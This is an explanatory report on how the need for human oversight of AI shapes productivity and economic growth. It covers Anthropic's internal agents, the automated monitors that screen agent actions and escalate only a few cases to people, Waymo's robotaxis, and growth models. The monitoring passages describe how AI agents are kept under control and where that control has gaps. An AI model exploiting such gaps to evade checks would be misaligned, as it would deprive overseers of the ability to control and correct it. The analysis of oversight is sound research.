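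Earlier in the year, forecasters disagreed widely about the size of that gap. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats this as a speed-up of about 40 times for human work and argues that about 5 times would be enough. The pace has now roughly doubled, and even the employees' generous estimates put the speed-up at only about 12 times, so 40 times looks far too high.

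The company told METR that AI has so far accelerated research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous contributions. A firm can therefore gain a lot from AI while people still supervise it, though more autonomy could still add to that gain. METR believes that other causes mattered more than AI in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Over the same period, the share of the work led by Claude rose from almost none to a quarter. The models also improved in those months, so either greater autonomy or better models could explain the growth.

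One of Anthropic's own tests compares human and AI direction more closely. Researchers there found 129 moments when a person had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model, Mythos Preview, 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A company that let Claude make every such decision would avoid many mistakes but lose many good choices. Whether it benefited overall would depend on how often its researchers choose badly, which the test was not designed to measure.

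Anthropic says it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive models without meaningful human oversight, even if doing so becomes technically possible, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026).

### What replaces the human time

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, or five to six for every employee the company had a month later. People cannot watch that many agents closely. As Mint reports, automated monitors instead check every action before it takes effect. The monitors blocked more than 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions agents made that month, or about one in 47,000.

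A second system looks for problems that develop more slowly. Each week it flags about 100,000 records of agent activity for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. Even at an hour each, 50 cases would take one person little more than a working week. This takes the tax firm's approach of checking only its riskiest returns to an extreme, and it has the same weakness, because people see only what the software selects. The published figures don't include how much harmful activity the monitors miss. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour rather than poor work, so engineers still have to judge the quality of the code.

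The agents are expensive to run. Business Standard reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, overtook the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. The value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

Suppose a firm starts spending as much on AI as on its staff, and its output doubles. Output per worker doubles, but so does combined spending on staff and AI, so output per dollar of that spending stays the same. Anthropic's real costs are presumably below the prices it charges customers, which would leave it some gain. More autonomy also tends to use more compute. In the Economic Index, the kinds of output on which users gave Claude more freedom tended to use more text processing, with a correlation of 0.68. Firms that replace supervision with compute therefore save less in total than they save on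 labour.

### Scientists and untested hypotheses

In other sciences, checking an idea often means running a physical experiment. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

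A scientist who saved seven hours in a 40-hour week would have time to do about 21 percent more of the same work. If she spends that time thinking of new hypotheses and her laboratory runs the same number of experiments, it will not produce more results. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates and did not compare assistive with autonomous AI. But its findings suggest that AI that proposed hypotheses without supervision would mostly add to the backlog of untested ones, unless machines could also do more of the testing.

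Machines can do the testing when the experiments run on computers. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents investigated how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

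People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. Nobody had to approve each experiment because the scoring was automatic. People still had to find out whether a high score meant a useful result, and the method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

### Cars without drivers

Supervision is unusually easy to measure in driverless cars. A robotaxi with a safety driver needs an hour of human attention for every hour on the road, however well the software drives. If remote staff replace the safety driver, the human time per trip depends on how many cars each worker can look after.

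Suppose staff cost $30 an hour and each car completes two rides an hour. A safety driver adds $15 to the cost of a ride. If one remote worker looks after 10 cars, the cost falls to $1.50, and with 40 cars it falls to about 38 cents. Most of the saving therefore comes from removing the driver. Removing the remote staff as well would save very little and would leave nobody to help a car that got stuck. Cleaning, charging, repairs and the car itself also cost money, so the price of a ride would fall by a much smaller percentage than the labour cost.

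Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. This matters economically because autonomous work can lower total output if its mistakes do enough damage. On this evidence, Waymo's cars do less damage than the drivers they replace.

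On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. After the ban, it stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to operate on city streets.

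Waymo's cars share the same software, so a mistake by a few of them can take the entire fleet off a type of road, whereas a taxi company whose driver enters a closed road loses only that driver for a while. The average crash rate does not measure this risk. Any firm that runs thousands of copies of one agent without supervision faces the same risk. When the firm finds a fault, it can correct all of the copies at once, but it may have to stop them all until the fix is ready.

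### What national productivity statistics can show

If unsupervised AI is making economies more productive, official statistics should eventually show it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes labour productivity, or output per hour worked, every quarter, and total factor productivity once a year. Neither measure separates work that people supervised from work that AI did alone.

Even a large effect would be hard to recognise at first. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises total factor productivity by about 3 percent by 2030, or roughly 0.8 percentage points a year over four years. Growth in US labour productivity often changes by more than that from one quarter to the next, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics later revises its figures. Productivity can also rise because firms invest in other equipment, or because a recession closes the least efficient businesses.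 A few years of strong productivity growth would therefore be weak evidence that AI of any kind had caused it.

Economic statistics undervalue much of what agents produce. When a firm writes software for its own use, nobody buys it, so statisticians value it mainly by what it cost to make. If agents write ten times as much software and the firm's spending on wages and computing stays the same, the recorded investment hardly changes. The benefit appears in the statistics only later, if the software helps the firm produce more of something it sells.

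The statistics can also overstate the gain from removing supervision. If the tax firm's one reviewer checks every return, the firm sells $2,000 worth of returns a day. If she checks one in ten, it sells $20,000 worth, and measured output per hour of her time rises tenfold. But the daily cost of errors rises from $200 to $9,200, so the value of the work minus errors rises only sixfold, from $1,800 to $10,800. If clients bear those losses, perhaps as penalties years later, the firm's recorded output never reflects them.

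The figures would be the same if she still checked every return but used software that made her ten times faster. To tell the two cases apart, statistical agencies would have to ask firms how many hours their staff spend directing, checking and correcting AI, and how much finished work those hours cover.

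## Why the last human tasks can hold back growth

A firm that is short of reviewers can hire them away from other firms, but an economy is limited to the people it has. If AI takes over most work, total output may depend on the tasks that people still do, including human oversight. Economists study this with task-based models, in which an economy needs many tasks, each done by either people or machines.

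### Automation and Baumol's cost disease

The economist Joseph Zeira published an early task-based model in 1998. People do each task until someone automates it, and machines do it from then on. In its simplest form, output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where α now stands for the share of tasks that machines do. Automation raises α. Since people invest part of any extra output in more machines, output per person grows in the long run at g / (1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology. If g is 1.3 percent a year, the economy grows by about 2 percent when machines do a third of tasks, 2.6 percent when they do half and 13 percent when they do nine tenths.

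In Zeira's model, automation therefore permanently raises the growth rate, which does not fit the historical record. Firms have been automating tasks since the Industrial Revolution, yet growth rates and capital's share of income were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. One explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, offers another, based on an observation William Baumol made in 1967.

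Baumol noticed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones, including many services, expand. Suppose a family spends half its budget on food and half on childcare, and the price of food falls by 90%. The family won't eat ten times as much, so most of its spending will go to childcare. Further cuts in the price of food will barely make it richer. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it means that growth comes to depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

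Computers show the same pattern. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but the share of US private-sector income going to information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Zeira's formula has an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. Aghion and colleagues set it below one, which makes the human tasks weak links. The arithmetic is simplest at one half. Suppose all tasks are equally important, machines do a share b of them and complete an amount X of each, and people complete an amount L of each of the others. Then

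output = 1 / (b/X + (1 − b)/L).

If X equals L, output is L. As machines improve, b/X shrinks towards zero, but (1 − b)/L stays the same. Output therefore approaches a limit of L / (1 − b). The table sets L at 1.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Output if machines are 10 times as productive as people | 100 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
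| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |

Automating the last 1 percent of tasks adds little to output when machines are only moderately productive. If machines are 10 times as productive as people, it raises output from 9.2 to 10 times what people alone would produce, but if they are 100 times as productive, it doubles output.

Baumol's point follows from the same formula. If machines do 90 percent of tasks and X equals L, human tasks account for 10 percent of spending. That share rises to 53 percent when machines are 10 times as productive and to 92 percent when they are 100 times as productive.

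This calculation assumes that workers don't change tasks. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, workers whose tasks are automated move to the remaining ones. Each remaining task then gets L / (1 − b) of human work, and the ceiling becomes L / (1 − b)². That is 100 times L at 90 percent automation and 10,000 times L at 99 percent. Real economies probably fall between these two cases, because an accountant can't quickly become an electrician.

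The movement of workers also explains how an economy can keep automating and still grow at a steady rate. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. If that fraction is 1 percent and the elasticity is one half, long-run growth is about 2 percent. People still earn about two thirds of all income even as their share of tasks falls towards zero. But this growth lasts only as long as machines keep taking over new tasks.

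Some of the lowest estimates of AI's economic effect depend on workers staying put. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, or half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. For any elasticity σ below one, the ceiling without movement is

L × (1 / (1 − b))^(σ/(1−σ)),

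which gives 19 percent if b is one half and σ is 0.2. If everything that AI freed moved to the other tasks and was just as useful there, the same elasticity would give a gain of 138 percent.

### Oversight as the last 5 percent

Suppose AI can do everything except direct, approve and check its own work, and this oversight makes up 5 percent of all tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and the amount of oversight stays the same, output can rise at most 20-fold. If all the workers AI replaced moved into oversight, there would be 20 times as much of it, and output could rise 400-fold.

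Better AI cannot raise either ceiling unless it also helps with oversight. A tool that halves the time each check takes would double both ceilings. Automating half of the oversight tasks would raise the lower ceiling from 20 to 40 and the higher one from 400 to 1,600.

Suppose that machines already do the other 95 percent of tasks and start out as productive as people. They become 30 percent more productive each year, while human work stays constant and nobody changes tasks. Output then rises 8.4-fold in the first decade, or about 24 percent a year. It grows by 8 percent a year in the second decade and by less than 1 percent a year in the third. If machines did every task, output would grow by 30 percent a year throughout. With the need for oversight, automation therefore still raises output by a very large amount, but it does not permanently raise the growth rate.

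These numbers hold only if an economy can use less oversight per unit of AI work as AI does more. If every piece of AI output needs a fixed amount of human time, as when the tax firm reviews every return, the elasticity is zero. Amdahl's law then applies to the whole economy, so more AI adds nothing unless people move into oversight, and output rises only 20-fold even if all of them do.

Oversight can also stretch much further than a twentieth. The tax reviewer who checks one return in ten stretches her time tenfold, and Anthropic's monitoring system passes only about 50 cases a week to people. Oversight is therefore a less rigid limit on growth than a task such as nursing, where less human time usually means less care. How rigid it is depends on what the law requires and how much damage unchecked errors do.

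Firms also have a growing incentive to find ways around human oversight. If overseers do 5 percent of the tasks and machines are 100 times as productive as people, overseers would receive 84 percent of all spending. Any method that safely replaced some of them would be extremely valuable to firms, as would many unsafe methods if someone else bore the losses.

### When the ceiling disappears

If the elasticity is above one, enough machine work can make up for a shortage of human work. At an elasticity of two, for example,

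output = (b × √X + (1 − b) × √L)².

Output grows without limit as X grows. In the next table, humans always do 5 percent of tasks, and only the elasticity changes. Nobody moves between tasks, and output starts at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if machines are 100 times as productive as people | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 20 |
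| 1 | 79 | 6,310 | None |
| 2 | 91 | 9,035 | None |

At an elasticity of two, the human tasks' share of spending falls from 5 percent to about half a percent when machines become 100 times as productive. People still add something, but the economy could do without them. Oversight would be like this if a firm could replace missing checks with more AI work, such as having several agents do the same job and comparing their answers.

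Most growth economists assume an elasticity below one. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it is usually between 0.5 and 0.67 in models of AI-driven growth. Aghion and colleagues give a theoretical reason. In their model of research, an elasticity above one would let ordinary investment in machines produce explosive growth without further automation.

The direct evidence is weaker. Most estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour across a whole economy or industry, not how easily AI work replaces human checks. Estimates of how easily compute can replace people in research range from not at all to very easily.

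### What past automation suggests

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much weak links have held back the US economy so far. It uses official data on output, labour and capital for private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four other industries from 1987 to 2017. The baseline elasticity is 0.3.

Official data do not record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's research tool list essential tasks for each sector and rate how far firms had automated each one in different decades. By its estimates, machines did about a third of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks humans still did.

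Jones and Tonetti then split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap.

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and other sources, such as better product quality. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

Jones and Tonetti estimate the baseline by taking the growth of labour's measured productivity, which was 2.3 percent a year in private business, and subtracting the part due to automation. Automation raises this measure because workers concentrate on fewer tasks as machines take over the others. The resulting baseline is at most −0.1 percent a year. Capital's share averaged 35 percent and TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5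 points.

They also estimate that if machines had improved just as quickly but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. Better machines contributed so much because firms kept giving them more of the work. If AI follows the same pattern, more capable models will eventually add little to growth unless they also take over tasks that people still do, such as checking.

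The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and this method could no longer rule out that machines and people improved equally fast. In the January 2026 version of the paper, which put the gap at 5 points or more, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

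They simulate a future economy in which automation speeds up research, which leads to further automation. If machines improve as fast as they have in private business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth, and growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In newer simulations that Jones presented in May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

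Jones and Tonetti run each case with and without a permanent 3 percent of tasks that only people can do. In the slow case, these tasks make no visible difference for about 75 years, because many other human tasks are still holding the economy back. In the fast case, they matter within decades. If machines can eventually do everything, income becomes infinite before 2060. This is impossible in reality, but it happens in the model because nothing then limits growth. If people keep the last 3 percent, growth eventually falls to the rate at which they get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5 percent a year, based on their judgement.

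A permanent requirement for human oversight would therefore reduce growth only slightly for a long time if automation continues at its historical pace, but far more if AI quickly took over all the other tasks.

### Is the past a good guide?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in this model improve productivity across all tasks, whereas real firms would concentrate on the bottlenecks. For example, the cost of oversight would give firms a strong reason to develop better ways to check AI. Coey also argues that AI may change the research process, so that parameters fitted to past decades no longer apply, and that the model should include digital workers whose numbers can grow through investment.

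*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes conditions under which machines could overcome the weak links even with an elasticity below one. In its model, machines become more productive as they gather data. If their productivity at the next task to be automated keeps pace with their productivity at the tasks they already do, automation overcomes Baumol's cost disease and machines eventually do all the work. Some oversight could be automated this way, because reviewers' corrections can serve as training data, but more data would not remove a legal requirement for a human signature.

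Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, based on a prediction that robots will match typical workers at general physical labour around 2030. The forecast depends on that date, but the argument about elasticity fits the formula. Once machines do every task, the limit is energy or materials rather than human labour, even if the elasticity is very low.

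The two sides disagree more about timing than about the mechanism. Jones accepts that automating intelligence could speed up growth, but argues that machines must first take over the vast majority of weak links.

### Fast growth before the ceiling binds

An economy that will eventually reach a ceiling can still grow very quickly before it does. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests this by modifying a model that Tom Davidson built in 2023, in which AI can do more tasks as developers train it with more compute. AI can eventually do every task in the original model, but in the modified version automation stops permanently at a chosen share of tasks.

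| Largest share of tasks AI can do | Peak growth of world output per year | Period of growth above 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | From 2037, without end |
| 99% | 81% | 2037–2100 |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 20% | 6% | None |

If people still do 5 percent of tasks, peak growth is only moderately lower than with full automation, and double-digit growth lasts 47 years. Growth of 10 percent a year for that long multiplies output by about 88. That is far above the 20-fold limit if nobody changes tasks, but well below the 400-fold limit if everybody can. Output can therefore grow this much only if people move into the remaining tasks or become much more productive at them.

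The dates depend on how much compute Davidson assumes automation needs, and they change if some tasks are much harder to automate than others. In one variant, the harder half of tasks needs up to a billion times more compute. Growth still passes 10 percent in 2038, but full automation takes another 41 years.

### Would the need for supervision prevent explosive growth?

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent. AI might need supervision because it invents facts or because people deliberately limit how much it can decide. In either case, Erdil and Besiroglu treat the supervised work as tasks that AI has not automated.

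They judge it "unlikely" that this would block explosive growth. They find it plausible only in an economy where a quarter of tasks stay human and the elasticity is about one third. They consider both numbers pessimistic, but admit they have little evidence about how many tasks would stay human.

Their formula assumes that workers can move to the remaining tasks and that unlimited machine work is available for the others. The table applies the formula to several cases and also shows how long output could grow at 30 percent a year before reaching the ceiling.

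| Share of tasks that stay human | Elasticity | Largest possible rise in output | Years at 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 8-fold | 8 |
| 25% | 1/2 | 16-fold | 11 |
| 5% | 0 | 20-fold | 11 |
| 5% | 1/3 | 89-fold | 17 |
| 5% | 1/2 | 400-fold | 23 |

Even the most pessimistic row allows for several years of explosive growth if automation happens quickly. If automation took 40 years, an 8-fold rise would mean growth of only 5.3 percent a year on average. So how quickly firms adopt AI matters as much as the share of tasks they leave to people.

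Assuming unlimited machine work may also overstate the gains. If AI could do only ten times as much work on each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even without human supervision. The supply of computers and robots would then limit growth before the need for human oversight did.

Governments could create a lasting bottleneck by requiring human supervision in places such as courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold back growth for decades, because the profits from evading or repealing them would be enormous. They expect rules on AI to work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. But a country can limit required supervision to a few sensitive sectors. The smaller the share of work the rules cover, the less they slow growth and the less pressure there is to repeal them.

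## How growth could change regime when AI becomes a worker

As long as an economy needs people for some essential work, the number of people eventually limits output. Growth models in which AI can do everything a worker does have no such limit. Many of them predict a regime change, a switch from one long-run pattern of growth to another when some quantity crosses a threshold. The quantity may be the price of an AI worker, the share of tasks that AI does alone or the amount that firms have invested in AI. Some of these switches follow from ordinary economics, while others appear only because the modeller built them into the model.

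### Labour that investment can produce

Firms can turn part of this year's output into machines for next year, but not into people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains that labour is therefore the scarce input, and that rich countries have kept growing only because technology makes each worker more productive. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the main lesson of research on very fast growth is that investment can add AI labour far more easily than human labour.

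A small model shows why this matters. Begin without AI, and keep technology and population constant. Output is

Y = K^a × L^(1−a),

where K is machinery, L is the number of workers and a is one third. People save 25 percent of output and invest it, and 5 percent of machinery wears out each year. Machinery grows until saving only just replaces what wears out, which happens at about 11.2 units per worker. Each worker then produces about 2.24 units a year, and growth stops. If assistive AI makes every worker twice as productive, output eventually doubles and growth stops again.

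Autonomous AI adds to the number of workers, so output becomes

Y = K^a × (L + M)^(1−a),

where M is the number of AI workers, each as productive as a person. Suppose one unit of output buys either one unit of machinery or one AI worker, and both wear out at 5 percent a year. Once AI workers far outnumber people, output is close to K^a × M^(1−a). Firms then do best with a third of their assets in machinery and two thirds in AI workers. If W is the total of the two,

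Y = (1/3)^(1/3) × (2/3)^(2/3) × W = 0.529 × W

growth rate = 0.25 × 0.529 − 0.05 = 0.082.

With AI workers, the economy grows by about 8.2 percent a year indefinitely, even though technology never improves. Without AI, doubling the machinery doubles the wear but raises output by only 26 percent, so wear eventually catches up with saving. AI workers allow investment to double every input, so output and saving double along with wear, and wear never catches up.

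### An autonomous worker also has to be cheap

If an AI worker costs c units of output instead of one, the long-run growth rate becomes

growth rate = 0.132 × c^(−2/3) − 0.05.

At a price of four, growth falls to about 0.25 percent a year, and above 4.3 it eventually stops. The AI is just as autonomous as before, but saving cannot pay for enough of it. The table also gives each price in terms of what a person produced before AI.

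| Price of an AI worker | In years of one person's output | AI workers per person in the long run | Long-run output compared with no AI | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.4 | None | The same | 0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.55 | 19% higher | 0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 6 | 4.3 times | 0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | No limit | No limit | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.45 | No limit | No limit | 8.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | No limit | No limit | 28% |

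Growth does not leap when the price falls below 4.3. It starts just above zero and rises as AI workers get cheaper.

Even several years of fast growth would not prove that the regime had changed. When AI workers first become available, the economy has plenty of machinery and few workers, so each additional worker is unusually valuable. If all new investment goes into AI workers at a price of four, output grows by about 7 percent in the first year and 53 percent in the first decade, before growth slows towards 0.25 percent. At a price of five, output still grows by about 5.5 percent in the first year, even though growth eventually stops.

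Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar calculation in dollars, in which growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save. If people save 25 percent, the limit is about $20,700. They estimate the actual cost at about $15,000, based on the price of AI hardware and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. The $15,000 estimate assumes that AI software uses computation as efficiently as the brain does. If matching a worker took ten times as much computation, their model would give growth of about 7.5 percent a year before subtracting depreciation.

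### Switches that the modeller builds in

Suzusho (2026), in *AI Investment and Economic Growth*, assumes that AI becomes viable only above a minimum level of investment. In the model, AI investment and education also make each other more worthwhile, so the same economy can end up on different long-run paths depending on what people expect. A minimum scale is plausible for a chip factory or a large training run, but the model assumes the threshold, so it is not evidence that a real economy has one.

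*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* models a more specific switch, in which AI researchers work below full efficiency until the economy has accumulated a critical mass of AI capital, six times the starting amount. Nobody has observed such a critical mass, and the modellers chose its value so that the economy would reach it at their target date, after about 46 years.

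Crossing the critical mass doesn't speed up growth. Below it, doubling AI capital also doubles the efficiency of each unit, so AI's research effort quadruples, whereas above it the effort only doubles. Another problem with the calibration is that it starts growth in total factor productivity at 4.6 percent a year, although the modellers got 1.0 percent for 2024 when they checked against past data.

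### The point at which firms start buying AI labour

A second kind of threshold comes from firms comparing prices. A firm buys machinery as long as that earns more than an AI worker would. As machinery per person grows, wages rise and the return on further machinery falls, until an AI worker becomes the better investment. In Trammell and Korinek's version, firms start to buy AI workers when

K / L > c × a / (1 − a).

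When a is one third, the right-hand side is half the price of an AI worker. At a price of 30, firms would need more than 15 units of machinery per person, and the economy without AI has only 11.2. But if other technical progress raised machinery per person by 2 percent a year, it would reach 15 after about 15 years, even if the price of AI stayed the same.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will eventually become profitable as long as machines that can do all work are possible at some price. Rising wages would be enough to make it profitable, although better AI would bring the date forward. The argument doesn't apply to assistive AI, because a machine that always needs a person costs more to run as wages rise.

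*Automation and Growth in the Solow Model* (Sriket, 2026) finds three possible outcomes, depending on saving and other features of the economy. Firms may never automate, they may automate up to a point where growth stops, or growth may continue without limit. All three appear in the price table above. Firms begin to buy AI workers when the price falls to about 22, and growth no longer stops once the price reaches 4.3. Between these two thresholds, autonomous AI has only a level effect, though it can be very large. Data showing that firms have started to replace workers would therefore show that the economy had crossed the first threshold, but not whether it had crossed the second.

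### A steep but continuous rise

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modelled in 2001 how computers might first help workers and later replace them. In the simplest version, growth is

growth rate = (t + α × n + γ × p) / (1 − β − γ),

where t is general technical progress (1 percent a year), n is population growth (1.5 percent) and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson assumes that they halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35 percent. The other terms measure how much each input contributes to output: α for human labour, γ for computers and β, which is 0.5, for all other capital. Before machines replace anybody, α is 0.25 and γ is 0.02. As machines take over human work, α falls and γ rises by the same amount.

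| Part of labour's role that machines take over | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| A quarter | 9.9% |
| Half | 17.5% |
| Four fifths | 31% |
| All | 45% |

The increase in growth is large but has no sudden jump. Even if people keep a fifth of labour's role, perhaps because customers want to be served by a human, growth is about seven times the original rate. However, Hanson's formula has an elasticity of substitution of one, so it leaves out the weak links that make the last human tasks limit growth so much.

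Nearly all of the acceleration depends on computer prices continuing to fall. If prices stopped falling once machines had taken over all the work, the formula would again give growth of about 4.3 percent. In the 8.2 percent example, AI workers never get cheaper, but growth continues because doubling every input doubles output. Hanson more cautiously assumes that output less than doubles, so investment alone cannot sustain growth.

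In a second version, people have a bigger advantage over machines in some jobs than in others, so computers take over one type of job at a time. Machine intelligence therefore has no single date of invention, but the change can still be quick. In one example, people's advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years, if computer prices kept halving every two years and output per person grew by 22 percent a year.

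Hanson defended such growth rates by citing an earlier projection, based on historical trends, that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He acknowledged that the date was very uncertain, and world growth has since stayed far below that rate.

### Growth that keeps accelerating

In the 8.2 percent example, the growth rate is high but constant. If technology also improves, the growth rate keeps rising, because each AI worker and machine produces more new AI workers and machines. With technical progress of 1 percent a year, growth would rise from 8.2 percent to about 17 percent over 50 years. Economists call this double-exponential growth, and it can build up fairly slowly.

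Hyperbolic growth is much more abrupt. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to output and starts at 8 percent a year. Output doubles in about six years, again in about three more, and again in about one and a half, and it becomes infinite after 12.5 years. Output can't become infinite in a real economy, so the mathematics shows only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

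Trammell and Korinek find double-exponential growth when machines can replace labour in production while technology improves at a constant rate, and hyperbolic growth when machines can also replace researchers. Both results hold even if AI is an imperfect replacement for people, as long as the elasticity of substitution is above one. A fixed input such as land can make growth steady in the first case. If land and other natural resources contribute 5 percent of output, the long-run growth rate is constant at 20 times the rate of technical progress.

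In one version of Hanson's model, growth accelerates without a separate research sector because technology improves with experience. When machines take over 3.6 percent of labour's role, the time output takes to double falls from 16 years to 13 months. At 4 percent, growth accelerates without limit. This result is a poor guide to timing because it depends so heavily on a tiny change in one number. It arises because Hanson assumes that computer prices fall almost in proportion to the number of computers ever used.

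### When AI does the research

Economists describe research with an idea production function. A common form is

growth of technology = k × R^λ / A^β,

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology and k is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. For technology to grow at a steady rate, research effort must keep growing, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast.

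Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that this ratio, the return to research, is about one third for the whole US economy, so research effort must grow by 3 percent a year for technology to improve by 1 percent a year. An assistive tool that makes every researcher more productive raises research effort only once, so it raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

AI researchers can keep multiplying, because better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more of them. Whether growth accelerates depends on how strong this feedback is:

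strength of feedback = (λ/β) × x / (1 − m),

where x is the share of research that AI does alone and m is the share of output that comes from machines and AI rather than people. Dividing by 1 − m accounts for the additional machines that a richer economy can afford. If the strength is below one, each round adds less than the last. Above one, each round adds more, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

If AI does all the research but people still do all the work they do now in production, m is one third. At Bloom's estimate, the strength is then one half, so an initial 10 percent improvement in technology eventually becomes about 20 percent, and then the process dies out. AI researchers could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas only if m rose above two thirds, which would require AI to take on more than half of labour's role in production as well. Erdil and Besiroglu put the required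 machine share at 0.68, using almost the same estimate.

The threshold is very sensitive to the return to research. Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates. The next table shows how large a share of tasks AI must take over before growth accelerates without limit, assuming the share is the same in research and production.

| Basis for the return to research | λ/β | Share of tasks AI must do alone |
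|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1/3 | 67% |
| Whole economy, if all researchers were equally able | 3/5 | 53% |
| Software, at the low end | 1 | 40% |
| Semiconductors | 5 | 12% |

The second row corrects for the fall in researchers' average ability as more people become researchers. AI would avoid this problem, because a firm can run many copies of its best model. The last row assumes that all technology improves as readily as computer chips have. That is far too optimistic, because the economy also needs houses and medicines, which are harder to improve.

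*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats these fields separately and lets progress in one speed up research in the others. Growth in this model becomes explosive once AI automates 13 percent of tasks in every sector, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article by the same economists in World Commerce Review. That threshold is close to the figure in the semiconductor row and far below the 67 percent that follows from the economy-wide estimate. In the model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

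Growth in the model also rises steeply before the threshold. Automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate. In a simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere makes output infinite within six years. Davidson and colleagues report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But the simulation assumes that software research needs no people, and in August 2026 even Anthropic had none of its AI research at that level of autonomy.

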